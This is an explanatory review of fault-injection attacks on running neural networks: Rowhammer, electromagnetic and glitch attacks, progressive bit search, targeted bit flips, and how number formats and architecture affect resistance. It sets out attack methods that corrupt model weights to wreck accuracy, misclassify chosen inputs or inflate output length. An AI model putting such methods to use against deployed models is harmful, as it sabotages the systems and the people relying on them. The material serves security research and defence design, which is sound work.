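# Neural network architectures that resist fault-injection attacks on inference

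## What is a fault-injection attack on a running neural network, and what counts as an architectural defence?

A trained neural network consists of a large set of stored numbers and a program that multiplies and adds them. Fault injection means deliberately disturbing hardware so that it stores or computes a wrong value. A fault-injection attack on a running network uses such a disturbance to corrupt the stored numbers or the arithmetic while the network is processing queries. The attacker doesn't alter the input, unlike in an adversarial-example attack, where somebody changes a picture or sentence until the network gives a wrong output. A corrupted number also stays in memory and can distort the answer to every query until someone reloads the model, whereas an altered input affects only the answer to that input.

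### What sits in memory

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a grid of weights W, adds a list of biases b, and usually passes the result through a simple non-linear function f, computing f(Wx + b). The outputs, called activations, are the next layer's input. Most networks also have normalization steps, which use a few more stored parameters to rescale the activations to a steady range. Training sets all these parameters, and running the network on a new input (inference) reads them without changing them. ResNet-18, an image classifier that appears often in this literature, has nearly 12 million weights, and language models have billions.

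The harm that one wrong bit can do depends heavily on the number format. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, describe the common ones. FP32, the standard format for training, spends 32 bits on a number: one for the sign s, eight for the exponent e and 23 for the fraction m. The value is

(−1)^s × 2^(e−127) × 1.m

FP16 uses the same layout with five exponent bits, ten fraction bits and an offset of 15 instead of 127. INT8 has no exponent. It stores an integer from −128 to 127, and the hardware recovers the real value by multiplying that integer by a scale that many weights share. Converting a network to small integers like this is called quantization, and INT8 weights take a quarter of the memory that FP32 weights do.

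A single bit flip can change a weight far more in FP16 than in INT8. If a weight of 0.05 is stored in FP16, flipping its top exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 65,536 and makes it about 3,300. An INT8 layer with a scale of 0.01 stores the same weight as the integer 5. *SANAI* (2026), a scheme for hiding error-correcting information inside the weights, explains that a flip in bit j moves an integer by 2^j. Flipping the sign bit causes the largest change, moving the integer by 128 to −123 and making the weight −1.23. This is a large error, but an ordinary weight in the layer could have the same value.

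But quantized networks are rarely quantized throughout. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues point out in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) that inference software keeps the biases of image networks in 32-bit formats and the normalization weights of language models in floating point. Rounding these high-precision tensors (blocks of numbers) would hurt accuracy, and they take up little memory. In the image networks they tested, the INT8 tensors held up to 99.8% of the parameter bits, but the remainder matters far more than its size suggests.

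### How faults happen and who can cause them

Most fault-injection attacks on neural networks use Rowhammer. Main memory (DRAM) stores each bit as charge in a tiny cell, and the cells sit in rows. Reading one row over and over makes cells in nearby rows leak charge. If a cell leaks enough before the memory's next routine refresh, its bit flips. Only some cells are weak enough to flip, and their locations differ from chip to chip, so the attacker also needs the victim's data to be stored in one of them. *SoK* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an introductory survey of fault injection, identifies Rowhammer as the only method it covers that works purely through software. The natural attacker is therefore a co-tenant, meaning another customer on the same cloud server or an unprivileged program on the same machine.

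The remaining methods require physical access to the device. In electromagnetic fault injection, a coil close to the chip emits a short pulse that passes through the packaging and induces stray voltages in the circuits underneath. In an experiment by Breier and colleagues, a single pulse corrupted about 6% to 7.5% of the bits in the stretch of memory they measured, whereas Rowhammer flips only a handful. A laser is more precise and can hit a single bit, but the attacker usually has to open the package first. Liu and colleagues put the price of electromagnetic equipment at $4,000 to more than $10,000, and that of laser equipment at $500 to more than $50,000.

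Voltage and clock glitches are the cheap option, at $50 to $600. The attacker briefly pushes the supply voltage or clock signal outside its proper range, so a circuit captures a value before the right one arrives. A voltage glitch is hard to aim because the supply feeds the whole chip. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026), a security evaluation of a processor design, notes that a clock glitch requires access to the clock signal. All these physical methods suit someone who holds the device, including the lawful owner of a camera or car part.

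Pulses and glitches can also disrupt computation, for example by making a processor skip an instruction. Breier and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which skipping one instruction changed the prediction of a small image network. Most designs for resistant networks, however, deal with bit flips in stored weights. Those flips persist from one query to the next, and a co-tenant can cause them without physical access to the machine.

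### Evidence from a real GPU

For years, researchers had shown Rowhammer only in the memory of ordinary processors, not in that of the separate graphics processors (GPUs) that run most neural networks. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated it on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also offer. They tested four of its memory banks and found eight bits that flip.

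There were only eight flips, and the team tried four of them on image classifiers with FP16 weights. Two of the four hit the top exponent bit of a weight. One of these cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%, and the other cut it to 0.02%, both below the 0.1% expected from random guessing among a thousand classes. Four other classifiers collapsed in the same way. The remaining two flips hit fraction bits, and no model lost as much as 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

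Each of these numbers is the worst result of 50 attempts, with the flip falling on a different weight each time, although eight attempts were enough on average to destroy more than 99% of a model's accuracy. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same card, with its error-correcting memory switched off, as it is by default. The team saw no flips on two other NVIDIA cards, the A100 and the RTX 3080, and could not determine why. On the A6000, none of the flips they found hit the top exponent bit of an FP32 weight. The experiment therefore shows that the threat reaches AI hardware, but gives little evidence of how much of that hardware is exposed. The Hacker News (2026) has since reported three further Rowhammer attacks on GPUs, one of which, GPUBreach, corrupts the GPU's page tables instead of any weights.

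### Choosing the bits

Random bit flips can ruin a network with FP16 weights, but they are less likely to ruin one with INT8 weights. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18, and its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. When they chose which bits to flip, 13 flips out of 93 million bits reduced its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%.

This was the first strong bit-flip attack on quantized weights, and its selection method, progressive bit search, is still the standard test for a defence. The attacker works on a copy of the network with a small batch of inputs, 256 images in the ResNet-18 case. The search needs the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and the gradient of the loss with respect to every stored bit. The gradient estimates how much the loss would change if that bit changed. One round goes like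 this:

1. In each layer, pick the bit with the largest gradient, flip it in the direction that should raise the loss, record the loss that results, and undo the flip.
2. Compare the layers, and make the flip permanent in the one where the loss rose highest.

The next round starts from the damaged network. ResNet-50 needed 11 rounds and the older AlexNet 17.

The search greedily takes the best single flip at each step and does not look for pairs of bits that do great harm only together. It needed thirteen flips, but a better search might need fewer. This affects any result measured with this search, because a design can raise the number of flips needed by making the network more robust or merely by making its gradients misleading.

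Rakin's group had simulated the flips. Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020), in *DeepHammer*, used Rowhammer to carry out the attack on real machines, searching only among bits that the machines' memory could flip. Between 2 and 24 flips reduced the accuracy of 12 quantized networks to that of random guessing within minutes. Those networks were small by current standards, but larger ones can also be vulnerable. Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025), in *BitFlipScope*, recount an attack on an 8-bit version of the language model Llama 3 8B in which three flips reduced its accuracy from 67.3% to zero.

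The attacks described so far are untargeted, meaning that they aim to wreck the whole network. A targeted attack changes the answer for particular inputs and tries to leave the rest alone. *T-BFA* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2020) defined three versions: send every input to one class the attacker chooses, send one class to another regardless of side effects, or send one class to another while preserving all other answers. In its best-known example, 27 bit flips made ResNet-18 label every picture of a hen as a goose, while accuracy on the other classes stayed at 59.35%. An operator who watches only overall accuracy could easily miss such an attack.

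Besides causing wrong labels, an attack can aim to waste the operator's time and money. *BitHydra* (2025) does this by flipping bits so that a language model produces extremely long answers. A defence that preserves accuracy under untargeted attack does not necessarily prevent targeted misclassification or these long answers.

Both kinds of attack differ from random flips, which hit bits by chance. Researchers describe random flips by a bit error rate, the probability that any given bit is wrong. Cosmic rays and an unstable power supply also cause them, so a design that survives random flips has some value even if nobody attacks it.

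### What the attacker knows

Progressive bit search needs the exact weights, and Yao and colleagues give two reasons to assume an attacker can get them. Training is expensive, so many services run published models whose weights anyone can download. Private weights can also leak through side channels such as a chip's power consumption or electromagnetic emissions.

*Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tests a defence for language models against attackers with three levels of knowledge. An attacker who knows nothing can only cause random bit flips. One who knows the architecture and stored weights, and can compute gradients, can run progressive bit search. The strongest attacker also knows the defence, including its exact settings, and can plan around it.

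Abumandour and colleagues consider a fourth case, between the first two, in which the attacker knows the architecture but has no weights, gradients or test data. Their attack identifies high-precision tensors by size and bit width, and can use a bit flip anywhere inside them. When the flips were placed ideally, it reduced each of the ten networks they tested to guessing in at least 81.5% of runs. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives less protection than earlier attacks suggested.

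The most informative test of a design is an attacker who knows the defence. For example, a defence can rearrange the weights to move the sensitive bits. An attacker who still aims at the old locations will then fail, but may succeed after repeating the search on the rearranged network. If a defence depends on secrecy, its designers have to state what is secret. *ObfusBFA* (2025), which transforms both the model and its code, meets this requirement. It assumes an attacker who knows the original weights, the software and the full mechanism, and lacks only the random numbers drawn during operation and the transformed result. Cryptographers treat ciphers the same way, keeping the key private but making the method public.

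### What makes a defence architectural

An architectural defence is a change to what the network computes, or to how it represents what it computes, that makes an undetected fault less harmful. Suppose a bit flips and nothing detects or repairs it. The defence has worked if the altered network still gives better answers than the ordinary one would with an equally serious fault.

Changing the number format, adding connections, and spreading each weight's influence over a whole layer all pass this test. Liu and Chen propose multiplying a layer's inputs X by a rotation matrix Q and its weights W by the transpose of Q. Since XW = (XQ)(QᵀW), the output stays the same apart from rounding, but the rotation changes the numbers stored in memory and the effect of flipping a bit in one of them.

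Other families of defence work elsewhere:

- Fault-aware training keeps the network's structure and looks for weight values that tolerate errors, usually by flipping bits during training. Rakin and colleagues tried a version of this in 2019, with one flip per training batch, and it did not help. With 93 million bits to cover, they argued, some vulnerable ones always remain.
- A runtime check looks for corruption while the network runs, then raises an alarm or repairs the damage. Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *BARE-AI*, built one from hardware counters that track statistics of each layer's activations and a small classifier that spots unusual patterns. The method of Karamat and colleagues comes in later still and finds the damaged part of a language model after an attack.
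- Hardware protection, such as error-correcting memory or running each computation twice, sits below the network and would work equally well for a spreadsheet.

Papers classify defences differently. *BitHydra* divides them into detection and prevention. Rahaman and colleagues sort them by the stage at which protection applies, and count range restriction, which clips activations to the interval they occupy in normal use, as a training-time method because its limits have to be worked out beforehand. But the clipping itself happens on every query as part of the function the network computes, and it limits the damage from an out-of-range value without detecting the fault. Range restriction is therefore architectural by the definition above, though a clip that also reported each value it caught would be a runtime check as well.

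*SANAI* is a borderline case, closer to a repair mechanism than to a change of representation. It resembles a change of representation because it stores parity information, the redundancy that makes errors correctable, in the weights themselves and needs no extra memory. But a decoder provides the protection by using this information to restore damaged weights.

### Measuring resistance

The usual measure is the flip count, the number of bits that must flip before the network reaches a stated level of damage. For image classifiers, that level is usually the accuracy of random guessing, which depends on the task. Abumandour and colleagues use 50% for a two-way choice and 25% for exam questions with four options. For language models, the level is often set in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, where higher is worse. Liu and Chen count the flips until perplexity passes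 100 and stop after 100 flips. If perplexity hasn't passed 100 by then, the flip count is above 100, but it could be 101 or 10,000.

Researchers can also fix the number of bit flips and report the accuracy or perplexity that remains. Either result should be reported with the clean accuracy (the accuracy with no fault present), because a design that starts out ten points worse has already lost some of the accuracy the defence is meant to protect.

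The effect of random bit flips should be measured as a failure rate over many trials, because an average can hide the severe failures. When Liu and Chen flipped random bits in OPT-125M, a small language model, at a rate of three per 10,000, most of the 500 trials ended near normal perplexity. But perplexity exceeded 100 in 26 trials and reached 6,442 in the worst. Some of those collapses were traced to a single point of failure, a bit that causes severe damage even if it is the only one flipped.

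All of these measures depend on the exposed bits, which are the ones an experiment lets the attacker flip. The experiment assumes that everything else is safe. Liu and Chen expose the INT8 weights of a language model's linear layers and explicitly exclude the quantization scales, the normalization parameters, the word embeddings and any data that a defence itself may store. *SANAI* assumes that errors occur in the protected layers but not in the regions that hold the parity information.

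Such assumptions can decide the outcome. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) ranks a network's parameters by how much damage changing them could do, then shields the highest-ranked ones. Shielding 1% of the parameters was enough to nullify the 2019 bit-flip attack on every model tested. If an experimenter happens to assume that an attacker can't change those parameters, the design under test will be credited with protection that comes from the assumption.

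The reverse happens when an attacker flips bits that the experiment left out. In a quantized ResNet-18, Abumandour and colleagues found that one random flip lowered accuracy by a median of zero percentage points when it hit the INT8 weights and 75 when it hit a high-precision tensor.

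## Why can one flipped bit ruin a large network?

Most single bit flips do little harm to a language model with billions of weights. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one random bit at a time in three FP16 language models. Averaged over the models, the worst-affected of 13 tasks lost about five percentage points of accuracy. Yet one flip in the wrong place can make a model of the same size output gibberish. To see why, we can follow a flip from memory to the output.

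### What the flip does to the weight

*SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) uses a weight of 0.5 as its example. In FP16, this weight has a sign bit of 0, exponent bits of 01110 and ten fraction bits that are all 0. The exponent bits encode 14 and the format's offset is 15, so the value is 2^(14−15) = 0.5. Flipping the lowest fraction bit gives 0.500488, and flipping the sign bit gives −0.5. Flipping the top exponent bit changes 01110 to 11110, which encodes 30, so the weight becomes 2^(30−15) = 32,768.

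Nearly every FP16 weight has a bit like this. Any weight smaller than 2 in size has a 0 as the top bit of its exponent, and trained weights are rarely larger. Flipping that bit turns a weight between 1 and 2 in size into infinity or "not a number", because its exponent becomes all ones. BF16, another 16-bit format common in language models, has eight exponent bits instead of five, so the same flip multiplies a weight by 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) instead of by 65,536.

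An INT8 layer with a scale of 0.01 stores 0.5 as the integer 50. Flipping the top bit gives −78, so the weight becomes −0.78, a change of 1.28. The change from the FP16 flip was about 25,600 times as large.

Huang and colleagues flipped each FP16 bit position separately in activations to compare the effects on accuracy. When Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered yes-or-no questions, flips in the top exponent bit reduced its accuracy from 84% to 62.79%. Flips in any other position left accuracy at 80.46% or higher.

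### What the activation does to the error

A linear layer computes each output as a sum of activations times weights, y_k = Σ_j x_j w_jk. If the weight w_jk is wrong by Δw, then the output y_k is wrong by

Δy_k = x_j Δw

and the layer's other outputs stay correct. Liu and Chen build their analysis on this local rule. The position j is an input channel, and the harm from a corrupted weight depends on how large the values on its channel are.

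Most channels carry small values. In one layer of OPT-125M, Liu and Chen found that channels typically stayed between −0.2 and 0.2, while one reached about 6. Such a channel is called an activation outlier. The INT8 flip above, which moved the weight by 1.28, changes the output by 0.26 on a channel at 0.2 and by 7.7 on the outlier. The FP16 flip causes errors of about 6,550 and 197,000 on the same two channels. The largest number FP16 can hold is 65,504, so a layer that writes its results in FP16 would turn the second error into infinity.

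Liu and Chen then checked whether outliers explain real collapses. They verified one single point of failure in each of three INT8 models and ranked the affected channel by the largest value it carried on ordinary text. In all three, the flip hit the top bit of the weight.

| Model | Largest value on the channel | Rank in its layer | Perplexity before | Perplexity after one flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
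| OPT-125M | 7.81 | 2nd of 768 | 25.17 | 2,480 |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.44 | 1st of 4,096 | 5.18 | 21,800 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 141 | 1st of 3,584 | 6.13 | 428,000 |

All three channels are in the top 0.3% of their layer. If single points of failure fell on channels at random, that would happen about once in 37 million tries. The Qwen figure is also worse than the perplexity of about 150,000 that a model would get by guessing evenly among Qwen2.5's roughly 150,000 tokens (the word pieces it reads and writes).

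Most top-bit flips on outlier channels probably aren't fatal, and three cases can't show otherwise. In a separate experiment, Liu and Chen ran 1,000 trials on Qwen2.5-7B in which each exposed bit had a 3 in 10,000 chance of flipping, and 3.4% of the trials ended with a perplexity above 100. If a single fatal bit caused each of those collapses, the model would have roughly 115 such bits among 52 billion. This estimate is crude because millions of other bits flipped in the same trials. But the Qwen channel in the table feeds more than 17,000 weights in its layer, so the top bits of most of those weights are probably safe to flip.

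### Damaging flips that look normal

The exponent bit makes single points of failure easy to find in floating-point models, but they also exist without it. Guo and colleagues looked only for flips that keep a weight within the range of the other weights in its layer, which rules out values like 32,768. They scored each weight by the size of its gradient times the largest change a permitted flip could cause, then simulated the 100 most promising flips.

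In BF16, one flip reduced all seven tested models, which had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to zero accuracy on both four-option exam questions and sentiment classification. Random guessing would score far above zero, so the damaged models had presumably stopped giving recognizable answers. When only INT8 weights were exposed, one flip pushed accuracy below chance in 11 of 14 combinations of model and task. The exceptions were Qwen3-4B, which took three flips on sentiment, and Gemma 3 12B, which took five on the exam questions and seven on sentiment. When the attacker could also flip bits in the high-precision tensors, one flip was enough for every model and task.

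Each evaluation used only 100 questions, and the results are the best of three runs. This is enough to show that such bits exist, but it is weak evidence for comparing models. Guo and colleagues treat the number of damaging bits, such as 8 in Qwen2.5-7B and 52 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as a sign of how susceptible a model is. But they tried only 100 candidates at a time, so these counts are minimums.

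The result implies that a safer number format still leaves single points of failure, even if it keeps every corrupted weight within its layer's normal range.

### Values that the whole network relies on

Many of the damaging bits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sat in the down projection of one early layer. Each block of a language model widens its list of activations, processes it and narrows it again. The down projection is the grid of weights that does the narrowing. When Guo and colleagues excluded that grid from the search, they still found 18 fatal bits, mostly in the down projection of the previous layer.

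An earlier paper, *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), helps explain where such a bit is located. Setting one down-projection weight of Llama-7B to zero raised perplexity from 5.67 to 1,211. Setting 7,000 other large weights to zero, some of them larger than that one, raised it only to 6.08. The critical weight multiplies an activation that is already large and makes it enormous. Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, then carry this value through the rest of the network. Without the weight, the model favours filler words such as "the". When Yu and colleagues restored the large activation by hand but left the weight at zero, they recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so losing the activation explains only part of the damage.

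Flipping the sign bit of a floating-point weight changes the weight by twice as much as setting it to zero would. A bit flip can therefore ruin a model by removing a value that later layers depend on, as well as by adding one that they can't compensate for.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test on ten models. In five, they zeroed the positions that Yu's team had published, and perplexity rose sharply. In the other five, they picked weights by size alone, and zeroing them had no measurable effect. They conclude that the effect isn't universal. The five unaffected models may still have critical weights that a search by size misses, but the result shows that a large weight need not be critical. The apparent damage also depends heavily on the measure used. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024,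 while accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

Large activations vary in importance too. According to *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), zeroing a few of them increased the perplexity of Llama 2 models enormously, but fixing them at their average values changed almost nothing. The network depends on having a roughly constant value there. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) extends the zeroing test to more models. Some were barely affected, and the paper identifies no clear sign that distinguishes them from the others.

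Some models are much easier to break than others. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) flipped INT8 bits one at a time, using 64 candidates from each of five selection methods. With one method, 61 of the 64 flips pushed Llama-2-7B's perplexity to 1,000 or more. The same method found 48 such bits in Mistral-7B and none in Gemma-2-2B, although progressive bit search did find three in Gemma. Wang and colleagues suspect that activation outliers account for part of the difference, but they haven't tested this. After 60 of the 64 flips in Llama-2-7B, the model answered at least 90% of multiple-choice questions with something other than A, B, C or D, often a line break or a blank.

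### From one wrong value to a wrong answer

A flipped weight directly corrupts one output of its layer, but normalization can spread the error to all the others. *ReaLM* (2025) shows that a single large error just before a normalization step skews the mean and standard deviation that the step uses to rescale every value. Suppose a step divides 4,096 values, all of size 1, by their root mean square. If one value becomes 1,000, the root mean square rises from 1 to about 15.7, and the other 4,095 values shrink to 0.064. The next layer then receives one huge wrong number and very little of the original signal. In the OPT and Llama models that *ReaLM* covers, the components that fed into normalization were much less resilient than the rest.

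The shape of a layer also seems to affect how much damage an error does. Huang and colleagues corrupted activations in different parts of the last block and found that the down projection, which narrows the list of activations, was the most vulnerable part in all three models. Corrupting it lowered accuracy on yes-or-no questions from between 82% and 85% to between 72% and 77%. The projection that widens the list was the most robust. They argue that widening spreads an error over many numbers, while narrowing concentrates it. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the pattern of results and did not test it by varying the widths.

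The network's last layer converts the final activations into a score for each possible next token. If the correct token still has the highest score and the model always picks the top one, the error doesn't appear in the text. If the model picks a wrong token, that token becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow. The flipped weight also keeps distorting the computation of every later token.

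### The average error from random flips

For random flips there is an exact formula for the damage to one neuron, which Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, derive. The neuron has n inputs x_1, …, x_n and integer weights w_1, …, w_n. Each weight has B bits in two's complement, the usual format for signed integers, where the top bit counts for −2^(B−1) and any other bit k counts for 2^k. Every bit flips independently with probability p. Let y = Σ x_i w_i be the clean output and y′ the output after the flips. The expected squared error, averaged over all possible patterns of flips, is

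E[(y′ − y)²] = p(1 − p) · (4^B − 1)/3 · Σ x_i² + p² · (Σ x_i(1 + 2w_i))²

The derivation goes bit by bit:

1. Let V_k be the amount that bit k counts for. A flip adds V_k to the weight if the bit was 0 and subtracts V_k if it was 1. Since this happens with probability p, the resulting error has variance p(1 − p)V_k².
2. The squares V_k² are 1, 4, 16 and so on up to 4^(B−1), and they sum to (4^B − 1)/3. This gives the variance of the whole weight's error.
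3. The average error of the weight is −p(1 + 2w), because the amounts V_k sum to −1.
4. Each weight's error reaches the output multiplied by x_i. The variances add up to the first term of the formula. The average errors add up too, and the square of their total is the second term.

When flips are rare, p² usually makes the second term small. In the first term, (4^B − 1)/3 is 21,845 for 8-bit weights, and the top bit contributes 16,384 of that, or three quarters. The activations are squared, so outliers also dominate. If one channel out of 768 has a value of 6 and the others have 0.2, that channel accounts for 54% of the expected error.

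The factor 4^B seems to promise a huge benefit from using fewer bits, since going from 8 bits to 4 divides the first term by 257. But the formula measures error in integer steps, and with fewer bits each step has to be larger. To convert to real units, Bacellar and colleagues multiply by the square of the scale S, assuming that no fault hits the scale itself. If the weights have to cover the range from −R to R, then S = R/2^(B−1), and the part of the first term that depends on B becomes

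S² · (4^B − 1)/3 = (4/3) · R² · (1 − 4^(−B))

Suppose flipping a weight's top bit changes the weight by R, and flipping each lower bit changes it by half as much as the bit above. The squared changes from flipping each bit separately then sum to 1.333R² for 8 bits, 1.328R² for 4 bits and 1.25R² for 2 bits. Going from 8 bits to 2 saves three quarters of the memory but reduces this squared error by only 6%, because the removed bits change the weight least and the top bit still changes it by R.

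Bacellar and colleagues list lower precision among the things that make a network resilient, and they extend the argument to networks built from one-bit lookup tables. Their mathematics supports choosing integers over floating point, because flipping exponent bit j of a floating-point weight multiplies or divides the weight by 2^(2^j). But it gives almost no reason to prefer 4-bit integers to 8-bit ones unless the range of the weights shrinks too.

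The formula also has limits as a guide to security. It assumes that bits flip independently, but real faults can cluster, as Bacellar and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker also looks for the most damaging flip, so the largest product of activation and weight error matters more than the average.

### Whether depth helps or hurts

To extend the result to a whole network, Bacellar and colleagues use a simple model. Let e_l² be the mean squared error after layer l. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by λ², where λ is the layer's gain, and adds new error ν from its own flipped bits:

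e_l² = λ² e_(l−1)² + ν

After L layers the total is

e_L² = ν · (1 − λ^(2L)) / (1 − λ²)

If λ is below 1, old errors shrink and the total error levels off at ν/(1 − λ²) as depth increases. If λ is exactly 1, the errors add up to Lν. If λ is above 1, the total error grows exponentially with depth. In a 32-layer network, the total error is about 2ν for λ² = 0.5, 32ν for λ² = 1 and about 1,700ν for λ² = 1.2.

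In the same model, if a single flip causes an error of size ν in layer l, the error's size at the output is ν · λ^(2(L−l)). When the gain λ is below 1, errors shrink on the way to the output, so flips in the last layers do the most harm. When λ is above 1, errors grow and early flips do the most harm.

Experiments on language models disagree about whether earlier or later layers are more vulnerable. Huang and colleagues found that early and middle blocks tolerated errors that the last three or four did not, although the gap was only one or two percentage points on science exam questions. *ReaLM* found earlier layers more vulnerable. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) reports an error rate of nearly 0.3 for faults in the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B and much lower rates in deeper layers. Guo and colleagues also found fatal bits mostly in the early layers of Llama, but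 in Gemma 3 12B they clustered in layers 11 to 17.

A single amplification factor for the whole network is probably too crude to explain why one flipped bit can ruin it. Non-linear functions and normalization can dampen a modest error. But an error that creates or destroys an outlier enters the skip connections, which carry it at full size to every later layer.

### What a designer can change

A designer can reduce the largest weight error that a flipped bit can cause. Replacing FP16 with INT8 lowers it from tens of thousands to about R, the largest weight magnitude the quantizer can represent. After that, using fewer bits has little effect, but halving R halves the worst error and quarters the expected squared error.

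The largest activation multiplies the error from a flipped bit. A designer can reduce that activation by clipping it or by spreading the outlier over many channels, as Liu and Chen's rotation does. Some models depend on their outliers, so clipping below a value the network needs would cause the same damage as the attack.

How the error spreads depends on each layer's gain, the inputs to normalization, and what the skip connections carry. These are harder to adjust than a number format because training also depends on them.

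Finally, a designer can change how many outputs one stored number affects. An ordinary weight in a linear layer directly changes one output. An image network reuses each convolution weight at every position in the picture, so one flip changes a whole map of outputs. A scale shared by an entire layer multiplies every output of that layer. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs, 8-bit weights and a single 32-bit scale, only about one stored bit in four million belongs to the scale. Random faults will almost never hit it, but an attacker who can choose which bit to flip would target it.

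## Does storing weights in fewer bits help?

The expected-error formula predicts that integer weights survive bit flips far better than floating-point weights, and that 4-bit integers do barely better than 8-bit ones. Both predictions can be checked against the electromagnetic experiment that Breier and colleagues ran on real hardware.

### One pulse, four number formats

The team prepared each of four image classifiers (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and the older VGG-11) in FP32, FP16, INT8 and INT4, which stores integers from −8 to 7. The classifiers sort photographs into 1,000 classes, so random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

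The memory chip under attack holds only 4 MB, so the researchers cut each network's weights into 4 MB chunks. For each of 352 chunks, they loaded the chunk, fired one pulse at the chip and read the damaged weights back. They then put the damaged chunk into an otherwise intact copy of the network and ran that copy on an ordinary GPU with 4,096 test images.

The pulse corrupted a slightly larger share of bits in INT8 chunks (7.51%) than in the other formats (about 6%), so any advantage INT8 showed must come from how it responds to errors.

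Almost all the floating-point networks collapsed. One pulse turned an average of 1.27% of the weights in an FP32 chunk into "not a number" (NaN), the marker for an undefined result. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so the damage spreads quickly. FP16 chunks had fewer NaNs, about 0.1%, but the range of their weights grew about a million-fold. In one FP32 chunk of ResNet-18, the weights ranged from −1.04 to 0.76 before the pulse and from about −3.4 × 10^38 to 3.3 × 10^38 after it.

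Integer weights can't do this, but using them didn't always preserve the network's accuracy. The table shows accuracy after a pulse hit a chunk at the front, middle or back.

| Network | Format | Clean accuracy | Front | Middle | Back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | INT8 | 68.8% | 0.07% | 0.68% | 6.37% |
| ResNet-34 | INT8 | 72.6% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 53.05% |
| ResNet-50 | INT8 | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.20% | 49.10% |
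| ResNet-50 | INT4 | 74.7% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 22.19% |
| VGG-11 | FP32 | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| VGG-11 | FP16 | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.84% |
| VGG-11 | INT8 | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.14% | 54.13% |
| VGG-11 | INT4 | 68.2% | 0.07% | 65.03% | 20.21% |

Breier and colleagues put the best INT8 accuracy at around 70%. VGG-11 achieved this with a damaged middle chunk, losing almost no accuracy. When the front chunk was damaged instead, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing.

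The size of one layer explains most of this. VGG-11 has a layer with about 103 million weights, which takes up 98 MB in INT8. A 4 MB chunk covers 4% of that layer, and the pulse corrupted around 15% of the bytes in a chunk, so only about 0.6% of the layer's weights changed. The early layers are so small that several fit entirely in one chunk. ResNet-18 has no layer as large as VGG-11's and fits into three INT8 chunks, so each pulse hit roughly a third of the network.

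But the large layer didn't help the FP32 version, even though each FP32 chunk covered only about 1% of the layer. VGG-11 needed both a layer large enough that each chunk was a small share of it and a format that kept each wrong weight small.

The errors this pulse caused may also have favoured integers. Many corrupted bytes came out as all 1s, or as all 1s except the last bit. In INT8 these bytes made up 7.1% of a chunk, roughly half of the corrupted ones. In two's complement, which Breier and colleagues give as the typical INT8 encoding, they stand for −1 and −2 on a scale that runs to 127. They therefore leave the weight close to zero, which large networks usually tolerate, although Breier and colleagues describe such a byte as pushing the weight to its maximum. In FP32, four bytes in a row with only the last bit of each at 0 would read as −1.7 × 10^38. A chip whose faults tended to produce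 −128 would be a harder test for INT8. Integers would probably still beat floating point there, but perhaps by less.

### Why four bits did no better than eight

INT4 did worse than INT8 wherever the table allows a comparison. One reason is that INT4 weights are packed more densely. A 4 MB chunk holds eight million INT4 weights but four million INT8 weights, so a pulse that reaches a fixed area of the chip damages twice as large a share of an INT4 network.

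The average flip also does more harm in INT4 than in INT8. By the error formula, flipping the top bit in either format changes a weight by R, the largest magnitude the format can represent. But INT8 also has four low bits that change the weight by R/16 or less, which INT4 lacks. The average squared change per flip is therefore about 0.33R² in INT4 and 0.17R² in INT8. The mostly-1s bytes were also worse for INT4. A byte of all 1s gives two weights of −1, and the other kind gives −1 and −2. These weights are much larger relative to INT4's maximum of 7 than to INT8's maximum of 127.

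The number of bits per weight doesn't seem to matter much when attackers choose which bits to flip. Rakin and colleagues introduced progressive bit search in 2019 and tested it on four ResNets of different depths, in 4-, 6- and 8-bit versions. Most needed fewer than 20 flips, with no obvious relation to the number of bits. In some networks a single flip is enough. elliothe's *Bit-Flips Attack and Defense*, the public code for these attacks, includes a log of a run on an 8-bit MobileNet-V2, a compact image classifier. One flip changed an early weight from −41 to 87, and accuracy fell from 71.1% to about 0.2%.

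INT8 doesn't protect a language model from heavy random corruption either. *SANAI* flipped 8% of the bits at random in an unprotected INT8 Qwen2.5-7B, and perplexity rose to about a million. That 8% is close to the error rate that one pulse caused in the INT8 image classifiers, although each pulse hit only one chunk of the network.

### One-bit weights

Storing each weight in a single bit fixes the amount by which a bit flip changes it. A binary network restricts every weight in a layer to +a or −a and stores only the sign, so a flip always changes the weight by 2a. Designers commonly set a to the average size of the weights that the layer would otherwise have.

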